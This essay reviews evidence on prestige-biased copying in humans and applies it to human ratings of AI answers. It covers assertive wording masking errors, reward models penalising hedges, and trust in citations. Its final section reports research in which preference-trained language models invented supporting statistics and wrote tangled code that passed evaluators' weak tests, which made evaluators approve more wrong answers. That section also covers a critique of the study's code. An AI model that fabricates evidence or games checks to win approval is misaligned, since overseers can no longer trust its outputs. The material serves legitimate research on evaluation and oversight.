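The newest experiment is much larger. Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 people in groups of ten to judge arrays of yellow and blue dots. Each person made ten judgements alone, then up to 40 with information about the rest of the group. This information ranged from "poor" to "very rich" across four conditions. A conference abstract (Cultural Evolution Society, 2024) appears to describe an earlier version of this work. In that version, a few people gained most of the influence, and these leaders were "typically, but not always, skilled".

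### What children pick up from bystanders

Young children seem to respond to a much smaller hint. Chudek and colleagues showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of the adults for ten seconds. The children then saw each adult alone, using a new toy, choosing a drink or naming an object. The odds that a child copied an adult were about 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. The effect appeared for toys, food and drink, but not for the names of objects.

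A second study, with 48 children, tested whether the effect carried over between kinds of activity. When bystanders had watched an adult use objects, children later followed her in using objects but not in choosing food, and the reverse held when bystanders had watched her eat. Children copied the watched adult about 69% of the time in the same kind of activity and 52% of the time in the other kind, which is no better than chance.

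This fits poorly with the idea of over-copying, which implies that a great hunter's admirers will copy his other habits too. In 2016 Chudek and two other colleagues tested over-copying more directly, by having adults perform pointless actions while getting stickers out of a puzzle box. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, children aged two to seven were as likely to copy pointless actions from an ignored adult as from a watched one. An earlier study had found that five-year-olds copied more pointless actions from their head teacher than from a stranger. But a head teacher is familiar and in charge, so that result may have little to do with prestige.

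### When there is a text to judge

Raters choose between texts, so the most relevant experiments vary who a text seems to come from. In a 2018 study, Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani first had people rate quotations shown without an author. They then credited the same quotations either to famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, or to invented ones, such as "Winston Perkins". Jiménez and Mesoudi report that famous names made no statistically significant difference to how much people liked a quotation. The ratings given without an author did predict how much people liked the quotation once it was credited to someone.

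Names may still matter in other settings. Liking a quotation takes no expertise, and the participants gained nothing by choosing well. They may also have assumed that Winston Perkins was someone they should have heard of. By contrast, someone who has to decide whether a medical claim is true may not be able to tell from the text alone.

Similarly, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* found a small effect of prestige and much larger effects of content. Participants listened to invented creation stories, read in either a high-prestige or a low-prestige accent, and then retold them. A high-prestige accent raised the odds of recalling a statement by about 16%. Information relevant to survival raised them by about 86%, and biologically impossible events, such as spiders turning into other animals, raised them more than sevenfold. The accent mattered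 most for statements with nothing else to make them memorable, and Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues conclude that people rely on prestige when the content gives them no other cue. But they measured memory, and a listener can remember a story without believing it.

However, people who know little about a subject don't always rely on prestige. In a study by Jan Verpooten and Siegfried Dewitte, telling people that portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York made art experts appreciate the portraits more but had little effect on laypeople. Jiménez and Mesoudi think the task mattered more to the experts and was still hard for them. They also cite an exploratory finding that anti-vaccination messages from doctors had an especially strong influence on people's decisions. The doctors had relevant expertise, and the decision could affect the reader's health.

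### Perceived skill and actual skill

Field studies can show whether people choose whom to copy this way when their livelihoods depend on it. In three Fijian villages, Joseph Henrich and James Broesch asked villagers whom they would go to if they wanted to learn about fishing, growing yams or medicinal plants. Villagers tended to choose people with a reputation for success, and a reputation in one field also made someone more likely to be chosen in the others. Egozi and Ram take this as a sign that people commonly copy those they perceive as successful rather than those who actually are.

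The researchers in Fiji counted how many villagers considered somebody successful but did not measure catches or harvests, so their data can't show how closely perceived success matched actual success. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that prestige-biased copying is useful only if prestige is linked to actual success, but they predict that prestige will follow perceived success more closely than actual success.

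Bad measures can also hide a real link. A study of the Tsimane of Bolivia found no significant association between prestige and plant knowledge. To measure prestige, the researchers asked villagers to name important men and explain their choices. About 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions, and villagers cited knowledge for only 2.5%. The researchers scored plant knowledge by treating the most common answer as correct, although it could be wrong.

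Another Tsimane study found that good hunters were well respected but had no more influence than others when a village meeting settled a dispute. Schooling and fluent Spanish did bring influence. Hunting had been losing importance in the village, and the researchers suspected that respect for hunters was left over from a time when the skill mattered more. If so, people can still have prestige for skills that were more worth copying a generation ago.

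Prestige can also come from an activity unrelated to the task. Brand and colleagues describe a companion study in which established community groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, took a quiz and then nominated one member to play a bonus round for everybody. They tended to choose the member with the highest quiz score rather than the one they most respected, whose standing had nothing to do with quizzes.

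All this evidence is about whom people respect or say they would choose, and there is less on whom they actually copy. A review of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership, covering 60 cultures, found that prestige went along with knowledge and skill. But the ethnographers rarely mentioned people preferentially copying those with prestige, perhaps because few were interested in how people learn. Records of online activity may help fill this gap. *Flexible learning* (2021), a study of collaborative programming competitions in which entrants could build on each other's code, reports a "key role for prestige in information transfer".

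### When influence feeds on itself

Mathematical models can show what happens to a whole population when people choose demonstrators by prestige. Egozi and Ram, whose learners weigh a demonstrator's apparent success against the number of people who have already copied that demonstrator, calculated how likely a better technique is to replace an older one completely. If a share x of the population starts with the better technique, and s measures how much more attractive its success makes it, the probability is approximately

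[1 − exp(−2 × s × Nₑ × x)] ÷ [1 − exp(−2 × s × Nₑ)]

Here Nₑ = α × N + (1 − α), where N is the number of people and α is the weight that learners put on success. Biologists call Nₑ the effective population size, meaning the size of a population without influence bias in which chance would matter just as much. As learners give more weight to the crowd and less to success, Nₑ shrinks and chance matters more.

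Suppose one hunter in a population of 1,000 invents a better arrow, with s = 0.05. If learners choose whom to copy only by success, the arrow has about a 9.5% chance of taking over. Even then, most good inventions die out early, because the inventor may not attract any followers. If learners put a tenth of the weight on success, the chance falls to about 1%. If they put a hundredth of the weight on it, the chance is about 0.16%, hardly better than the 0.1% chance of a new arrow with no advantage.

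Paying attention to the crowd can sometimes help. Egozi and Ram also simulated learners who each chose the best weight to give success versus earlier learners' choices. Early learners relied more on success and later ones more on earlier choices, and their errors were less than a tenth as large as with any fixed weight. Relying on earlier choices makes sense if the first learners judged carefully. But the simulation calculated the best weight using the ideal value of the trait, which a real novice doesn't know.

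Whether copying prestigious people helps or harms depends on whether prestige stays linked to skill. Nakata and colleagues note that if prestige and success go together closely, copying by prestige works like copying by success, so useful skills can accumulate. Their own simulations had populations copy one of two equally good traits, so they show how quickly a population can switch from one trait to the other, but not whether it ends up with the right answer. Models based on first-order cues, such as dress or a confident manner, usually assign each person a fixed prestige at the start, so they can show the effects of a link between prestige and skill but not how that link forms or breaks.

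Nakata and colleagues discuss a 2008 model in which people gain prestige through behaviour that lowers their reproductive success. The behaviour can still spread because others copy prestigious people.

### Why confidence is easier to fake than deference

People treat confidence as a sign of ability. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite evidence that groups tend to give assertive, confident members higher rank, and Chudek and colleagues cite several studies in which young children preferred to learn from more confident people. How reliable this sign is depends on how often people who know nothing also sound confident.

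Suppose half the speakers in a group know the subject, and 80% of those who know it sound certain, compared with 40% of those who don't. A speaker who sounds certain then has a two-thirds chance of knowing the subject, so listeners benefit from favoring such speakers. If the speakers who don't know the subject notice that people respect confidence, and 80% of them start to sound certain too, the chance falls to one half, and listeners can no longer use confidence to judge who knows the subject.

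The ignorant can make this change because sounding certain takes little effort and carries little risk, at least until somebody checks what they said. Some first-order cues are harder to fake. People can't give away what they don't have, so generosity is one of these, although a rich heir can be generous without being good at anything. Accents are also hard to fake, which is one reason Berl and colleagues used them. Assertiveness in an AI answer is easy to fake, because a language model can generate a firm wrong claim as easily as a hedged one.

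Deference is harder to fake because the people who defer have to give something up. A novice who carries a hunter's meat and follows him around all day loses time he could spend with a better hunter. Even if a bad hunter attracted some novices, they would probably leave after a few unsuccessful hunts.

But this protection depends on seeing real people defer. Atkisson and colleagues produced attention with a random-number generator, and Chudek and colleagues told actors where to look. Chellappoo mentions a study of online comments in which artificially adding an upvote made further upvotes significantly more likely. When deference is shown as a number, such as a follower count or leaderboard rank, whoever controls the number can fake it fairly easily.

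### Could it just be common sense?

Chellappoo doubts that experiments like these require a special bias. She imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who consults her mother, her doctor and the National Health Service website, and then gives up soft cheese. Nobody would need prestige bias to explain this, because the woman wants a healthy baby and can say why she trusts each source. Yet researchers have used prestige bias to explain why pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain toxic fish, a practice they learn mostly from older relatives and partly from respected "wise women". Chellappoo argues that the same ordinary reasoning could explain both cases.

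She also objects to how experimenters define prestige. Under the theory, learners follow whoever attracts other learners' attention, and the experimenters define a prestigious person as someone who attracts attention. She compares this to defining depression as low serotonin in order to test whether the two are connected. The comparison seems a little unfair, because the children could have ignored the bystanders, and the experiment would have found no effect. But she is right that such a result is about attention, and it may not extend to prestige in the everyday sense. Acerbi and Tehrani used the everyday sense and found no effect of prestige.

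The quiz is a good test of her main argument because it is fairly clear what a sensible player should do. A player who just wants the $20 should copy the highest scorer when scores are visible. When scores are hidden, the player should copy whoever was chosen by people who could see them. If the early copiers saw only random numbers, it makes no difference which information the player asks for. The players behaved roughly this way, except that they copied too rarely, which prestige bias doesn't explain either. The results therefore support Chellappoo's alternative about as well as they support the theory of prestige, although Brand and colleagues present them as support for the latter.

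The arrowhead experiment looks like better evidence for the theory, since students kept following random viewing times even though they could see accurate scores. Chellappoo replies that the students had to read a number of seconds and work out what it meant, which sounds like deliberate reasoning. They may also have assumed that people who looked at an arrowhead for a long time had chosen it, in which case they were following the majority. Nobody had told them that the times were random, so they could have made the mistake by reasoning sensibly from misleading information.

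The best reply is that the children seemed unaware of whom the bystanders had been looking at. Chudek and colleagues asked all 48 of them at the end of the second study. Only 22 picked one of the two adults, and 12 of those were right, about what guessing would produce. Yet the children had copied the watched adult in 69% of the matching tests. It is hard to describe this as reasoning about who was likely to know best if the children couldn't remember the fact they were supposedly reasoning from. Chellappoo herself accepts that such unawareness would count in favour of prestige bias.

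The reply isn't decisive because the question came after several other tasks, and a child might have noticed the bystanders, used the information and then forgotten it. The children also copied the adult only in the kind of activity in which they had seen the adult attract attention, as a sensible learner would.

Defenders of the theory could instead say that it doesn't matter how people arrive at their choices. Chudek and colleagues write that the theory predicts behaviour and does not specify the mental process behind it. Natural selection might have favoured copying prestigious people whether the copiers acted on instinct, admiration or careful thought. Chellappoo's answer is that "prestige bias" then just names a pattern that we could already explain by people's goals. Her answer is hard to rebut when the aim is to explain raters' errors, because the automatic version of the bias is the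 one that predicts people will follow prestige even when they have reason to know it is uninformative. The control groups in the quiz came closest to testing this. They leaned towards the worthless record, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

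## Assertive wording and missed factual errors

Of the biases that researchers have found in human ratings, leniency towards assertive answers looks most like prestige-biased copying.

### Changing the tone of an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things such as making sloe gin. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic well. For others, they instructed the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. They also requested some answers in simple language and some in complex language, and collected a baseline group with no such instruction.

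Paid online workers then annotated 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Changing the tone might also affect how often the models were wrong, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the figures below exclude refusals.

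| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If every error the raters marked was real, they missed about 43% of the wrong answers in the cautious group, 79% in the baseline group and 91% in the assertive group. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only a sample. Raters also overlooked more misrepresentations of information in the request when the answer was assertive.

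The raters' instructions asked them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers.

Unlike assertive wording, complex language did not lead raters to miss more errors. They missed about 76% of the wrong answers in the group whose instruction asked for long words and technical terms, as an expert might use, compared with 80% in the group with simple language. If raters were responding to any sign of expertise, technical vocabulary should have made them more lenient too.

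The researchers' checks are the weakest part of the study. They knew the hypothesis, and an assertive tone is hard to miss. The 300 examples covered five groups of answers, or about 60 each, so the rates of 12.5% and 24.6% probably come from about 6 and 14 wrong answers. That is too few to be sure that the assertive answers contained more errors. But raters marked about three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, and nothing in the researchers' checks suggests that the cautious answers were worse.

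The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so raters were not comparing the same content in two styles.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by changing only a few words. They showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of why the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable or unacceptable. They had put an error in most of the explanations, such as a missing step or an invented detail. They chose at random whether the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

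Confident wording lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 60% of people would report an error in neutral wording, about 48% would report it in confident wording. This is better evidence that tone itself reduces scrutiny, although the errors were in moral reasoning and participants had no facts to look up.

### Do raters also prefer assertive answers?

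If raters miss errors in assertive answers but don't score those answers higher, preference training isn't especially likely to make an AI more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Raters may have liked answers because they were assertive, or answers that were good for other reasons may have seemed assertive to them. It is harder to tell which because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. People tend to find an answer persuasive when they already think it is good, which would raise the correlation regardless of the answer's tone.

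The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence, since the researchers controlled them. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, and those written under the assertive one scored slightly above the baseline. Refusals may partly explain why the cautious answers scored lower.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of workers checked 900 answers for ten types of error and another group scored the quality of the answers. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One reason may be that people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer. Another may be that the estimate relied on the errors workers marked, and workers agreed least about factual errors. If they often missed or misjudged those errors,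 the analysis would understate how much a factual error matters to somebody who notices it.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that preference training makes an AI structurally indifferent to truth, because the reward depends on the impression an answer makes. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since factual errors did lower the scores slightly. As the earlier example with assertive and hedged answers showed, even a modest reward for correctness can keep accuracy from falling.

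Hosking and colleagues also report what they call preliminary evidence that training had already made models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality, but the two models differed in size, maker and training data. All five models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's assistants.

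### The penalty for doubt

The result could mean that raters reward confidence or that they punish doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined this question in several human preference datasets used to train an open reward model. They searched the texts for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic certainty was also more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). When Zhou and colleagues compared texts in pairs, those with expressions of doubt did worse than both emphatic and plain ones. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

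A plain statement may already sound confident enough. In another part of the study, 25 people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

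The reward model trained on these preferences had a much stronger bias than the raters. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities. Plainly worded answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful answers means that the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. Human raters had chosen plain texts over doubtful ones only about 9% more often. The two figures come from very different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certain one.

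Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They took two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

Both papers also compared AI models before and after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. Comparing versions within one family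 of models gives stronger evidence than comparing Llama 2 with Command. But the preference-trained version of Llama 2 had also been trained on example answers, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Reward models and assistants since then

Reward models still had this bias in 2026. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The five also included the old reward model that Zhou and colleagues had examined, which showed the bias, as did at least one other.

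Fein and colleagues stated that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. They hedged answers by starting them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, the opposite of the order they should have followed. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

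The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and used the average difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each model scored plain answers higher on questions where it could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Leng and colleagues had earlier reduced a similar bias by training reward models to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones.

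These fixes suggest that a developer who knows about the penalty for doubt can remove much of it without changing the raters. It is harder to tell whether leading developers do this, because Fein and colleagues tested open reward models, not the assistants that companies train with their own reward models.

Recent evidence on assistants is mostly second-hand. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes the confidence that models express in words as often miscalibrated, meaning that it doesn't match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models tend to prioritize decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Both papers base these statements on earlier studies, so they don't show how assertive the newest assistants are.

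An assistant's tone may not come only from raters, either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counts expressions of certainty and doubt in training texts and finds that they vary by subject. An AI could learn from those texts when to sound sure, even if raters had no preference for it.

### References that nobody checks

An AI can also easily make an answer look authoritative by adding references to sources. In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and others tested how human and AI judges respond to answers with invented references. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), susceptibility to such cues was one of the weaknesses they found. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted the method for AI judges, adding made-up support in the form of books, websites or quotations from famous people.

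In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five references. For some participants the references were relevant, and for others the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions.

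Participants trusted answers with references more than answers without them, even when the references were random, although relevant references increased trust more. They trusted answers with five references no more than answers with one. Participants could see a reference's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with references. Those who looked reported less trust, which may have been because of what they saw, or they may have looked because they already doubted the answer.

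Ding and colleagues attribute the effect to social proof, the tendency to accept what other people appear to accept. A reference would then resemble a second-order cue, except that it shows deference to the cited source rather than to the answer.

Votes from ordinary users show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more references. In a model of users' preferences based on a sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.29 for the number of references that supported the claim next to them and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant references. These are correlations, so users may have preferred answers with many references for some other reason.

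The sources users favoured weren't especially prestigious. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did better than expected, while those that cited Wikipedia did worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad or not current enough for users' questions.

People who know the subject and can open the sources seem harder to impress. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers with access to the cited papers judged answers to scientific questions. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. *SciArena* (2025), which introduced this dataset, reports that the researchers preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. In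 a smaller dataset, experts penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

This contrast fits the prediction that people rely less on stand-ins for quality when they can judge quality directly. But the two groups also differed in what they asked and why, so expertise may not explain all of the contrast.

References also affect AI judges, though not always by gaining their trust. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven AI models true and false claims with real, invented or no references. On average, adding a reference made every model's replies less accurate, and the prestige of the journal or other venue hardly mattered. The harm was greatest when an invented reference accompanied a true claim, even though trusting the reference would have led the model to the right answer. With false claims, invented references made three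 of the models more accurate. The references seem to have caused confusion or suspicion rather than deference.

### A cue about the speaker or a feature of the text

Ordinary ratings can't show whether raters treat confident wording as evidence of the author's competence (a first-order cue) or prefer the wording itself (a content bias), because they would pick the same answer either way.

Some people do draw conclusions about the source of an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* about labels that show how confident a chatbot is. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already "double-checked" the answer, so there was no need to verify it. But others took the label as the chance that the answer was right, or as the share of it that matched a source, and several switched between meanings during the interview.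 A label next to an answer also prompts more thought about the answer's source than the wording of a sentence does.

Park and colleagues' results, however, suggest that participants did not infer a more competent speaker from confident wording. The wording made them report fewer errors but hardly changed their agreement with the system's verdict or their trust in it to make similar judgements. If they had thought the system more competent, their trust should have risen. But the study measured trust with a single question on a seven-point scale, which could miss a small increase.

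Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. As an attention check, they sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same AI had given to a different question. Raters marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. Their poor impression of the answer had apparently affected their judgement of its accuracy. Hesitant wording could also give a poor impression and make an answer seem less accurate, without making raters think that its author was incompetent.

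People also don't always give more weight to a confident AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) examined how people respond to an AI lie detector. The more confident the AI was that somebody was lying, the more participants' ratings differed from its own. With a less accurate AI, the average gap grew from about 6 points when the AI was undecided to about 40 when it was very confident. Some of that growth may be automatic, because an extreme verdict is further from a moderate opinion. But the gap grew less when the AI was confident that somebody was telling the truth, so people seem to have resisted the accusation in particular.

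The evidence so far slightly favours the content-bias reading, mostly because of Park and colleagues' result on trust. Wording may also affect some raters in one way and some in the other.

One test would be to change who raters believe wrote an answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI judges saw the same answers with different author labels. The judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by an ordinary person's, an AI's, and those of unknown origin. Repeating this with human raters would show whether they care who wrote an answer, but not whether assertive wording makes them think of an expert.

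A two-stage experiment could test that. Raters would first read answers from two named assistants that gave the same content, one in confident wording and the other with hedges. Both assistants would then answer new questions in the same neutral style. If raters had taken confident wording as a sign of competence, they should rate the new answers from the assistant that had sounded confident higher and miss more errors in them. If they only preferred confident text, neither difference should appear, because the two assistants' new answers would be worded in the same style.

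The experimenter would also tell half the raters at the start that a program had added the confident and hesitant phrases at random. This should keep those raters from deliberately inferring anything from the phrases, but not from responding to them automatically.

| How wording affects raters | Neutral answers from the assistant that had sounded confident | Confident answers when raters know the phrases are random |
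|---|---|---|
| They deliberately infer competence | Rated higher, unless raters know the phrases were random | No advantage |
| They automatically infer competence | Rated higher, even if raters know | Still rated higher |
| They prefer confident text | No advantage | Still rated higher |

A halo could also carry over to an assistant's later answers if raters had simply come to like it. The experiment could check for this by including a third assistant that was warm and friendly but no more confident than the hedging one. If its neutral answers gained as much as the confident assistant's, liking would be enough to explain the carryover.

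Raters should also answer each question themselves first and say how sure they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI more easily persuaded participants who were less sure of their own answers, so differences in knowledge could otherwise obscure the effect of wording. If confident wording lowers the share of people who report an error from 60% to 48%, as in the example based on Park and colleagues' estimate, the experiment would need about 270 people in each group to detect the difference four times out of five. An effect that has to carry over to later answers would probably be smaller, so detecting it would take more people.

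## Wrong answers approved under time limits

Changing the wording of an answer shows researchers what raters miss, but not what an AI will do once it is trained to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from the same AI before and after preference training. After training, people approved far more of the wrong answers. A later review of the code casts doubt on the half of the study that looks most like a reward for seeming authoritative.

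### Correctness, human judgement and the training proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, here a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a reward model.

Developers have often seen training raise the third reward without raising the first. In one older case, an AI rewarded by an automatic score for summaries learned to write barely readable ones. This did little harm because anyone could see that the summaries were bad. It is worse if the second reward rises too, because then the people checking the AI believe that it has improved.

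Measuring all three rewards requires tasks with known right answers. Wen and colleagues used reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), for which the AI chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. They also used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers ran preference training three times, twice for reading and once for programming. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the AI for passing the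 two simplest tests for each problem. This proxy correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59. The students' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly better, at 0.63, and their correlation with true correctness was 0.49.

None of the three runs used the verdicts from the main, time-limited evaluation as a reward. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model for reading had no time limit, and the programming reward imitated how students checked programs but did not use their verdicts.

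### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage and the AI's argument. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the AI before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question.

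| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by between 50% and 62%.

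The false positive rates cover only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so the trained AI can't have looked more convincing just by failing on harder questions. This leaves about 100 questions for each comparison, enough to make differences of 18 to 24 points unlikely to be chance but too few to measure their size precisely. The increase was fairly general, with nine of the ten programmers and over 70% of the reading evaluators making more mistakes after the AI was trained.

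In the first reading run, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues had already dropped ten of their 45 evaluators for low accuracy in a practice round, particularly those who blindly agreed with the AI. If some people simply defer to a competent-sounding answer, the screening probably removed the worst cases.

Lack of effort doesn't explain why evaluators approved wrong answers. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the AI was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

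Raters also said how confident they were, but the payments in the programming task distort those answers. A student who claimed to be 100% sure earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75%, the payments were $4 and $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but $2 by admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

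### Persuasive arguments and unreadable programs

On the reading task, the trained AI got better at arguing. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and drifted into defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, it stuck to its answer. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones supported its answer. For a question about open-access journals, it produced quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing with the answer.

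This fits the idea that evaluators reward apparent competence, since a consistent argument with figures in it is a plausible first-order cue that its author knows the subject. But an evaluator who believes an invented quotation may just be relying on false evidence, without deferring to anyone. She might have made the same mistake even if she thought the author was unintelligent but had good sources. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the tone or the apparent author of an argument. Evaluators also didn't see whom other people trusted, which rules out prestige bias in the strict sense.

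The programming result is harder to explain through authority. After training, the AI's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that make a program easier to follow), more tangled logic, and fewer of the careless errors that students looked for first. Since the students couldn't follow the code, they relied on tests, and the wrong programs passed them. In one example, a program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the AI's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but students could easily find its mistake.

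The students approved these programs because their checks were too weak to find the errors. I don't think their behaviour supports the idea that tangled code impresses people by looking sophisticated. Someone who defers to an expert has less reason to test the expert's work, and the students tested slightly more. Yet approval rose by more on programming than in either reading run.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the AI directly on correctness. It gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this reward ignored the quality of the argument, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The imperfect rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the rise in false positives, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

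### What the reward models couldn't see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) began as an attempt to build on the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trained an AI with the study's code, and it chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. When they looked for the reason, they found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the AI's argument, so it could not check whether the argument was true.

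The AI itself received only the beginning of the passage, because the software cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86–88% of cases it said no. In those cases the AI can only guess, and since the reward model can't distinguish good guesses from bad ones, the AI can raise its reward only by arguing better.

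They then repeated the run that used the general reward model, but gave both the AI and the reward model the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the AI reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. A reward learned from ordinary people's preferences was evidently good enough to teach the AI to answer correctly, as long as the full passage was available.

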